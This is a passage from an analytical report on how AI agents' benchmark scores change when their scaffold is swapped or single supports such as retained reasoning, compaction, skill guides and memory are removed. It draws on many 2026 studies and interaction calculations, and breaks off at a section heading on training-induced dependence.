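Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute of this kind. One group of researchers reported that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters about as well as people. Another group changed the order of the alphabet, found that the models did much worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did poorly without a tool for running code. On this view, the models failed because they counted poorly, so the result did not show whether they could reason by analogy.

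The reasoning budget raises the same problem. A model may fail a question on a small budget and answer it correctly on a larger one, so a low score on a small budget is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

ComtradeBench supports the objection too. Whenever GPT-4o obtained the records, it removed the duplicates perfectly. Its scores of zero came from failing to reach the first page, so they don't show that it couldn't remove duplicates.

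A further experiment can sometimes show whether a model lacks an ability or lacks something it needs before it can use that ability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, tests a step with no help on the earlier steps, with correct results for them, and with false results. If correct results raise the score, the model could do the step but lacked something it needed first. If the score stays low, the model probably can't do the step. The false results show whether bad input makes the model perform worse than it does with no help. For GPT-4o, the equivalent test would be to put the records into the prompt and ask the model only to clean them.

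The support must not perform the step the experiment is meant to test. Otherwise, one could blame any failure on a lack of support, because enough support can make almost any model succeed. With ComtradeBench's original scaffold, even a script with no language model scored 96.8.

Wu proposes distinguishing these claims by specifying which system has a capacity, at what time, for which tasks, and with what inputs and resources. All 14 successful runs support the claim that GPT-4o can remove duplicates from records it has already obtained. The claim that it can collect and clean the records by itself held in 14 of 30 runs. Reynolds's 90% and 45% can likewise both be correct, as results under different conditions.

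Someone relying on the system needs to know the lower score whichever explanation is right, since a student who could have solved the problem with paper still hands in a wrong answer without it. The explanation matters more for choosing a repair. If the model has the ability and lacks only a condition for using it, a small change may be enough, such as a larger reasoning budget or an error message explaining that page numbers start at 1. If it lacks the ability, the operator needs to restore the original support or provide a substitute.

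## What happens when the whole scaffold is replaced

An operator who can't restore a lost support may have to move the model into a different scaffold. OpenAI's customers had to do something like this when the company closed the Assistants API. To measure the effect, researchers run one model on the same tasks in several complete scaffolds. In some studies the success rate falls by half or more, but in others it changes no more than it does when the model is run again in the old scaffold.

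### Large gaps

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is the plain agent loop. The second, planner-actor-rater, has separate roles for planning, doing and reviewing the work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Starace registered the design and predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

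On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of the questions correctly in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56% in ReAct, a gap of 28 points. These figures leave out attempts that failed because of a compatibility error between Anthropic's service and the test software. The error occurred mainly in the two planning scaffolds, so counting those attempts as failures shrinks the gap to 14 points. The other four models had gaps of 6 to 26 points at this level, depending on the model and how the errors are counted.

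The scaffolds differed in tools as well as structure. ReAct kept its original tools, including a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Both planning scaffolds improved Opus's results by similar amounts, so the tools may account for much of the 28 points. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are clearer evidence that structure matters. On the easier level, Haiku answered only 22.6% of questions in the planner-then-executor scaffold, about half its best rate. It did clearly better in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, which had the same tools.

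Starace had planned to let the models reason before acting but switched reasoning off to control costs. A required planning step may matter less to a model that already reasons, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, contains even larger gaps. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) highlight its results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a scaffold called SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, a retention of 0.26, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points. SWE-agent was made for software engineering. In the general-purpose scaffold, Gundlach and colleagues explain, the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search.

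Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks on the work and no way to shorten the history. Their full scaffold added all three and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each.

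They report that the scaffold caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model did. That ratio depends heavily on their choice of three models, which they picked for their nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. With a weaker model in the group, the variance between models would have been larger and the ratio smaller.

### Small gaps

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three scaffolds that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They ran seven models in all three and also reran models with nothing changed, to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. The choice of scaffold also hardly affected which files the model edited.

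They also ran four of the models on up to 445 of the benchmark's easier tasks. Scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, although the two scaffolds have little in common. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line and which doesn't manage the context window.

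*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between individual runs.

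These shares make the scaffold look less important than it can be. Inkling solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% in a scaffold called Pi. The variance of those three rates is about 0.001. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result, at Inkling's average success rate of 88.5%, is

0.885 × 0.115 ≈ 0.102.

The scaffold explains only about 1% of the variance in Inkling's results. Yet moving Inkling from OpenCode to Pi nearly doubles its failure rate, from 8.4% of tasks to 15.9%. The other two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so their success rates could not vary much between scaffolds.

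Two smaller comparisons also found little difference. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models once each in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points. They emphasise cost instead, since OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another scaffold, Goose. Part of that difference probably comes from how the tokens were counted, because Goose's figure works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly few for an agent that has to resend its history.

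In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether its own simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were limiting models' performance. It compared models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a test like this could miss a moderate effect.

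### Equal scores with different failures

Two scaffolds with the same success rate may fail in different ways. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode and a scaffold called OpenHands-SDK had the same pass rate with each model. By their classification, OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of its 100 attempts, while OpenCode and Goose never did. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A user who moves from OpenCode to OpenHands-SDK would have to check finished work more carefully.

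*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, found a similar shift from one kind of failure to another. On one group of cases, a GLM model in a scaffold called ZCode acted too early in 66% of attempts and failed to act in 1%. In another scaffold, Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, so the total failure rate hardly changed.

The same study ran a Qwen model on 570 cases in two scaffolds, three times in each. Judged by the majority of the three runs, 75 cases succeeded only in the first scaffold and 59 only in the second. The totals differ by 16 cases, under 3 percentage points, but a user who needed one of the 75 would have lost it by switching to the second scaffold. Liu and Han's reruns show that some of these changes are due to chance. They also looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably did better. On 12 tasks, two scaffolds had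 different outcomes in both of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times on 5 of those tasks, about as many as chance would produce.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because some studies compared more similar scaffolds than others did. Liu and Han compared finished products that can all do the same basic work. Even without a file-editing tool, for example, a model in mini-SWE-agent can edit files from the command line. Starace's scaffolds, by contrast, reached the web in different ways, and many GAIA questions depend on finding something there. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold lacked functions that their full one had.

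Even a minimal scaffold may do well if it gives the model enough steps. Zhang and colleagues limited every attempt to 50 steps. Liu and Han found that, on the hardest tasks, one model averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. A tight limit could therefore cause a slower scaffold to fail at tasks it might otherwise complete.

Another reason is how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on coding tasks and found substantial differences with each of three models. But Liu and Han point out that one scaffold there scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is larger than any gap between scaffolds described here. Smaller faults of this kind are common. Two of Dan and colleagues' scaffolds would not install on some tasks until they repaired the test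 environment, and METR had to rescore correct answers that its software had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks. Users who move a system to a new scaffold can make the same mistakes, so these faults are a risk in deployment too.

The type of task matters too. Most of the work in repairing code needs only a command line, which every serious coding scaffold has. Scaffolds may differ more on longer projects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave four models 58 chains of coding requests and compared mini-SWE-agent with three other scaffolds. None of the three raised any model's success rate. In five of the twelve comparisons, the other scaffold did worse than mini-SWE-agent by more than chance would easily explain.

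A single run can show a gap between scaffolds that shrinks with more runs. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which would have counted as significant if it had been the only run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. Chance could also produce the 8-point gap in Vats and Golev's study, which is four tasks. It can't plausibly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34-point loss on the leaderboard, which is 17 of 50 tasks.

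### A swap is milder than a removal

Each scaffold in Liu and Han's study ran the model's commands, returned the output and kept a history of the work. Swapping scaffolds replaced one version of these supports with another, but an outage may remove them without a replacement. Small performance gaps between working scaffolds therefore don't show that a model can work without support.

In the earlier notation, we measure the effect of a swap by comparing S(m, c₀, j) with S(m, c₂, j), where c₂ is a different complete scaffold. Even if the two scores are equal, the score after a removal, S(m, c₁, j), could be zero. Zhang and colleagues compared full and minimal scaffolds, which is closer to a removal, and all three of their models scored at least 8.5 points lower with the minimal one.

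Replacing a scaffold can also remove a support that nobody had recognized as one. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode solved 70.1%, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han identified a limit on the length of a single response as the likely cause. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase is consistent with their explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

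### Scaffolds that help one model and hurt another

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the OpenCode scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. That gap was the largest of 21 such comparisons on a small set of tasks, so luck probably exaggerates it. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. Still, OpenCode's results relative to the other scaffolds varied across the seven models more than chance would easily explain.

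The effect of changing the scaffold can depend on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. An interaction can be large even when the average effect is close to zero. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, for a total of 53,100 attempts. Averaged over the eleven models that ran in all five scaffolds, the scaffolds' success rates ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%.

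Individual models moved much further. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63.0% of attempts in OpenClaw and 53.2% in Claude Code, a drop of 9.8 points. Claude Fable 5.2 went the other way, from 60.0% to 63.0%, a drop of −3.0. The size of the interaction for this pair is the difference between the two drops:

9.8 − (−3.0) = 12.8 percentage points.

The average drop between the same two scaffolds was only 2.4 points.

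Some of these differences concern how the model writes up its answer. In the restaurant task, the answer had to name the files that supported it, and an attempt failed if it missed any requirement. GPT-6.1 Sol failed solely because it missed the file requirement in eight of nine attempts in Codex, but in one of nine in OpenClaw. Across all scaffolds, the models chose the right restaurant in nearly all attempts.

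Other interactions between model and scaffold affect the work itself. In *BOBA*'s coding chains, GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests it was supposed to keep passing in 26% of chains with mini-SWE-agent, and in 36% to 62% with the other scaffolds. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. This may be partly because developers train some models inside a particular scaffold.

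How much a scaffold's effect depends on the model varies by benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues found that one specialised scaffold made every model they compared on a scientific benchmark cheaper and more accurate, but the effects on GAIA were mixed. An operator can't tell which pattern applies by testing only one model.

### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

Older coding results suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Guo and colleagues collected published SWE-bench scores, which ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. However, each model was tested with a different set of scaffolds, and scaffold design may have improved in the meantime. Scores also tend to bunch together as they approach the maximum.

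The data did not support Starace's prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive. With the interrupted attempts excluded, the gaps on GAIA's easier level shrank from the weakest Claude model to the strongest (25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus). On the harder level, however, they were 26, 22 and 28. A strong model may need little help with easy questions and still benefit from a better scaffold on hard ones.

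*ShellBench* allows a broader check with newer models. The table lists the models from strongest to weakest by average score, with each model's success rates in its worst and best scaffolds. Retention here is the lowest rate divided by the highest.

| Model | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Gap (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4 | 65.3 | 9.9 | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 5.3 | 0.92 |
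| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 64.7 | 11.5 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1 | 63.7 | 9.6 | 0.85 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1 | 56.0 | 17.9 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 4.2 | 0.91 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 5.0 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.1 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.9 | 41.9 | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 39.2 | 9.0 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.2 | 23.4 | 5.2 | 0.78 |
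| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1 | 21.3 | 6.2 | 0.71 |

A model's strength is a poor guide to how much a new scaffold will affect it. The six strongest models have an average gap of 9.7 points, compared with 6.9 for the six weakest, so they are more sensitive in points. By retention they are slightly less sensitive, at 0.84 compared with 0.80. Both differences are small relative to the variation within each half. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol have almost the same average score, but Sol's gap is more than twice as large.

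### What can be forecast

Suppose an operator knows a model's success rate in OpenClaw and wants to predict its rate in Claude Code. The best simple guess from *ShellBench* is to subtract the average drop of 2.4 points. The actual changes ranged from a 5.0-point gain to a 10.6-point drop, and the guess would have been wrong by about 5 points on average. The error would probably be larger for a new model or a different kind of work, because here the average comes from the same models and tasks it is used to predict.

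Rankings are often easier to predict than scores. If a new scaffold lowers every model's score by 20 points, the order stays the same. *ShellBench*'s rankings in OpenClaw and Claude Code have a correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two weakest models came last in both, but GPT-6.1 Sol fell from first to fourth because the leading models' scores were close. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested three models on long AI research tasks, found the same order in all three scaffold settings.

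How closely two scaffolds agree in ranking models depends strongly on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. With many tasks, it roughly equals the limit described earlier on how reliable a ranking from only one scaffold can be. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. At the low end, the ranking in one scaffold barely predicts the ranking in another. The estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals run from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

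Gundlach and colleagues used much of the same leaderboard data and found that switching scaffolds had little effect on rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but changed them substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a more optimistic result from trying to predict agents' full benchmark results using only some of the tasks. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings of agents in an unfamiliar scaffold had a correlation of 0.92. Predictions of their scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of the variance, compared with 90% when the method could also learn from other agents in the same scaffold.

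These forecasts show that an operator may need only about half of a benchmark to rank systems after changing the scaffold. They still require running every agent on the selected tasks in the new scaffold, so they don't show that anyone can work out the new ranking from results in the old one.

Even a correct ranking may be little help to someone who depends on the system. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 22 points in both SWE-agent and the general-purpose scaffold. But Sonnet failed on 32% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 66% in the general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 failed on 54% and 88%.

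## What happens when single supports are removed

Researchers measure what one support contributes by removing it, keeping everything else the same and running the test again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the removal also changes the instructions, the token budget or the scoring, the difference in results no longer measures that support alone. Many published comparisons do not meet this standard, including the best known, which changed two supports at once.

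### Stored reasoning and old context

In OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 test of July 2026, keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and switching to compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as many tokens.

When its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt, the model thought less before each move and was better at sticking to one strategy over time. The bug in Claude Code took away this retained reasoning for users. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, so removing it may hurt their performance more.

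The other change was to handle long histories with compaction instead of cutting only the oldest messages. A board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the official scaffold's limit of 175,000 characters holds at most about 42 boards. People need about 50 moves to finish one level of the public game vc33, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it. With compaction, a rule that the model discovered early can stay in the prompt. Compaction also frees space in the context window. Cutting only the oldest messages keeps the window nearly full, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

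A drop on this benchmark is not the same as a drop in success rate. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, defines the score for a completed level as

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a typical good human attempt and a is the number the model took. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. If losing a support makes a model take twice as many actions as a person, its score for that level is only 25%, even though it still solves it. Someone who only needs the task finished may therefore lose less than the scores suggest.

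ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in both of its scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Reasoning kept, with compaction (%) | Notes only (%) | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 98.6 | 62.7 | 35.9 | 0.64 |
| Extra high | 98.4 | 59.3 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| High | 99.9 | 54.8 | 45.1 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 98.4 | 38.6 | 59.8 | 0.39 |
| Low | 98.0 | 17.5 | 80.5 | 0.18 |
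| None | 96.7 | 35.2 | 61.5 | 0.36 |

With both supports, reasoning effort hardly mattered, and an operator who chose low effort would have lost less than one point. Without them, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The runs were also more expensive without the supports, at $26,000 to $50,000 compared with $17,000 to $23,000 with them.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance variation may explain why the model, with only its notes, did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. Alternatively, a model that can't reason privately may write more of its plan in its visible reply, which the scaffold carries forward.

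### A scaffold that works in one game

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could read the boards and send valid moves but needed a hand-made strategy. That strategy suited the game TR87 but was useless in BP35, so the average over the two games, about 49%, is not representative of either.

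Removing this scaffold would lower the model's score by 97.1 points in TR87 and by zero in BP35, where the model had no successes even with the scaffold. A small drop is therefore reassuring only if the model scored well with the scaffold.

ARC Prize excludes scaffolds built for the benchmark from its official leaderboard. In his reply to OpenAI, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, such as compaction. Operators have a similar reason to distinguish task-specific scaffolds from general settings, since a scaffold with built-in strategies may not help with a task its designers did not foresee.

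### Why single drops do not add up

OpenAI published the score with both supports and the score with neither, but not the two in between. All four are needed to find out how the supports work together. Let y₁₁ be the score with both supports, y₁₀ the score with only the first, y₀₁ the score with only the second, and y₀₀ the score with neither. Then

interaction = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

If the interaction is zero, the drop from losing both supports equals the sum of the two single drops.

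Consider a system with two supports that can substitute for each other, such as a web search tool and a store of saved documents. It scores 80 with both, 78 with only the first, 77 with only the second, and 30 with neither. The single drops are 3 and 2 points, so adding them predicts a score of 75 after losing both. The real score is 45 points lower:

80 − 78 − 77 + 30 = −45

Now consider two supports that need each other, such as a search tool that returns only links and a browser that opens them. The system scores 80 with both and 40 if either or both are missing. Each single drop is 40 points, so adding them predicts a score of zero, but the system still scores 40:

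80 − 40 − 40 + 40 = +40

Substitutes are the more dangerous case for someone relying on the system, because each support looks almost unnecessary when only that one is removed, and the large loss appears only when both fail. With substitutes, the order of testing also matters. In the first example, adding the first support to a bare system raises performance by 48 points, while removing it from the full system lowers it by 3.

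GPT-6 Astra's results contain a real interaction of almost the same size. Treat maximum reasoning effort as one support, with low effort as its reduced form, and the preserved context as the other:

98.6 − 62.7 − 98.0 + 17.5 = −44.6

Lowering the effort alone reduced the score by 0.6 points, and removing the preserved context alone reduced it by 35.9. If these effects simply added together, doing both would reduce the score by 36.5 points, but the actual drop was 81.1. The difference arises partly because both scores with preserved context are too close to the benchmark's 100% maximum for extra effort to show much benefit, though this limit does not make the joint loss any smaller.

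For some supports, the drops in score from removing each one separately add up to roughly the drop from removing them together. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-to-Architecture*, tested an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 241 simulated science tasks. They removed three supports singly, in pairs and all together: cards of task knowledge, checks that block mistaken actions, and a memory of what the agent had already observed. The full system scored 85.2. Removing a single support lowered the score by between 14.3 and 20.2 points. These three drops total 49.3 points, and removing all three supports together lowered the score by 47.5. The drops for the three pairs total 99.4 points, compared with 98.6 if each pair's drop were the sum of its two single drops.

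A likely reason is that each support prevented a different kind of mistake. Without the cards, the number of tasks with factual errors rose from 4 to 28. Without the checks, the number with actions that the rules would have blocked rose from 0 to 30. Without the memory, the number with repeated observations rose from 14 to 48. Drops can add up when supports protect different tasks instead of substituting for each other on the same ones. Wang and colleagues ran each reduced system only once, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

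### Thirty-two combinations of five parts

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, measured all 32 on/off combinations of five scaffold parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Four of the parts are short instructions. Planning, for example, tells the model to decide what information it still needs before each action, and memory tells it to keep track of what it has found. Tool use provides commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.

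The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, and GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems. Liu also tested a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, two small Qwen2.5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models had only four steps per attempt, so the results may not carry over to long agent tasks.

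Removing parts sometimes improved performance. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average F₁ score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.177 with all five parts and 0.233 with tools alone over ten repetitions (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, removing only planning raised the model's accuracy from 24% to 42%, though that comparison comes from one run.

Structured reasoning and reflection also seem to depend on each other in the HotpotQA scores. The table gives the results for these two parts when the scaffold includes tools but not planning or memory.

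| Parts present besides tools | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Structured reasoning only | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Reflection only | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Neither | 0.284 | 0.233 |

In the first run, removing either part alone lowered the score by more than 0.05, but removing both raised it slightly, giving an interaction of +0.126. Over ten runs, the interaction shrank to +0.045. Interactions are harder to measure than single scores because they combine the random errors of four results. If those errors are independent and of equal size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of one score.

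A single run can give the wrong direction for the effect of removing a support. In the first run, removing memory from the full scaffold raised the score from 0.210 to 0.254, but over ten runs it lowered the average from 0.177 to 0.170.

Liu also fitted a formula that adds up a fixed value for each part. It explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores, which Liu takes as evidence that the effects are mostly additive. But tools alone account for 86% of the variance, with scaffolds averaging 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them. The fixed values of the other four parts explain only about two fifths of the rest. The formula therefore predicts the loss of tools much better than the loss of any other part.

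Removing tools is the study's nearest equivalent to losing a search engine. With the other four parts in place, removing tools cut the score from 0.210 to 0.027 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.372 to 0.096 for the larger one. It also removed the command for submitting an answer, so these drops overstate the effect of losing search alone.

The effect of the instructions depended on the model. When the scaffold contained only tools and reflection, removing reflection raised the smaller Llama model's score by 0.072 and lowered the larger one's by the same amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five parts, so adding the four instructions together made almost no difference. Liu suggests that unnecessary parts do less harm to more capable models, but only the smaller Llama's HotpotQA results include repeated runs.

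### Removing skill documents

Tests of newer models give better evidence of what happens when an agent loses its skill documents. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares results on 87 tasks with and without guides chosen by people, usually with three attempts under each condition. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalyses 7,554 of the benchmark's public runs. The average score was 48.75% with the guides and 30.06% without, a drop of 18.7 points and retention of 0.62.

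These are the results for three models in their own developers' command-line scaffolds:

| Model | With guides (%) | Without guides (%) | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 19.7 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.2 | 43.0 | 18.2 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.8 | 36.0 | 24.8 | 0.59 |

The same models' scores fell less on average in the OpenHands scaffold, by 15.3 points compared with 20.9. This may be because OpenHands often adds 48 skills of its own. The benchmark's maintainers found them in four of the six "no-skill" runs they examined, so a test that appears to remove all skills may leave some in place.

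Some of the largest drops have little to do with the model's ability. In one task, the agent calculates a distance from earthquake data, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of the reference. The reference uses a map projection that only the guide names, so an agent without the guide can use a reasonable method and still fail. Zhang and Long found three tasks with gaps of this kind, on which the average score fell from 79.6% to 5.0% without the guides. Excluding these tasks reduces the overall drop from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

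*Beyond Gain* (2026), which tests when developers can safely retire a skill, excludes a travel-planning task because the task's grader checks whether the agent used functions supplied by the skill. An agent that meets 10 of the 11 requirements without those functions scores zero. Including the excluded tasks barely changed the study's averages, but the result for this task alone would be misleading about what the model could do.

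Removing a guide might sometimes help, but this is much less certain. SkillsBench reported lower scores with guides on 13 tasks. In Zhang and Long's data, scores were lower with guides on 17 tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Scores were significantly higher with guides on 26 tasks. On one task, guides raised the average score by 38.1 points in one batch of runs and lowered it by 28.2 in another, although the guide files were identical. The data could still miss some real harm, because there were at most three attempts per condition for each model and scaffold.

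Zhang and Long also examined a rule that decides whether to load a guide based on the model's score without it. When they replayed the rule on the recorded runs, it seemed to improve results by 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels that showed which runs had used a guide, so that the guides could have no effect, and the rule seemed to improve results by 4 to 7 points. It was selecting lucky runs and counting the luck as improvement. An operator who removes supports that seemed useless in a few test runs can make the same mistake.

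### Memory, stored rules and shortened histories

Memory and skill documents may substitute for each other, since a model starting with a fresh prompt can find out how to do a task from either. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that would test skills with memory on and off, but does not yet report results.

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, had Gemini 3.1 Pro play Slay the Spire 2, a card game that requires hundreds of decisions. The model won six of ten games with strategy guides and summaries of past games, six with the guides alone, and four with neither. Removing the summaries didn't change the number of wins, but the study didn't test the summaries alone, so we can't tell whether they could have replaced the guides. Ten games per condition are also too few to tell whether the difference between six wins and four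 was due to chance.

Compared with a bare scaffold, the same guides and summaries, made from Gemini's games, raised Qwen 3.6 27B's average game score from 14.6 to 26.9 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average comes from only five games, and neither model won any.

Losing memory probably hurts performance most when the memory holds information that the model can't easily find again. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that stores rules about side effects its tools do not report. When the researchers removed these rules from an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash, one measure of task completion fell from 75.0 to 40.0.

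A memory can also become less useful while it remains in place. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports an average score of 83.1 for a system with a memory of past attempts and a map of typical workflows. Removing the memory lowered the score by 5.8 points, and removing the map lowered it by 3.6. Keeping both but replacing the specialised procedure for updating them with a generic one lowered it by 9.7 points, slightly more than the other two drops combined. Checking that the memory is switched on would not detect this loss.

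Compaction can lower performance when the full history would have fitted in the prompt. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added supports one at a time to the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and tested them on 200 tasks in which an agent recreates an existing program. Adding context compression reduced Qwen3.7-Max's prompt tokens by 54% and its score by 4.9 points, and reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt tokens by 77% and its score by 3.9 points. The researchers suggest that the shortened histories lost requirements and debugging details that the models still needed. Compaction replaced a scaffold that kept old messages in this test, whereas in OpenAI's test it replaced one that discarded them.

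Hu and colleagues also tested all their additions together. For Qwen3.7-Max, file tools alone added 4.6 points and specialised helper agents alone added 5.9, but the complete scaffold added only 7.4. The complete scaffold included compression, but they did not test removing it alone, so compression's effect there could differ from the 4.9-point loss it caused in the minimal scaffold.

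## How training inside one scaffold creates dependence

Models differ in how much they depend on a support, partly because their developers trained them in different scaffolds. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model to repair code, each in a different scaffold. When the researchers swapped the scaffolds, each copy lost between half and two thirds of its successes.

### How a model learns a scaffold's conventions

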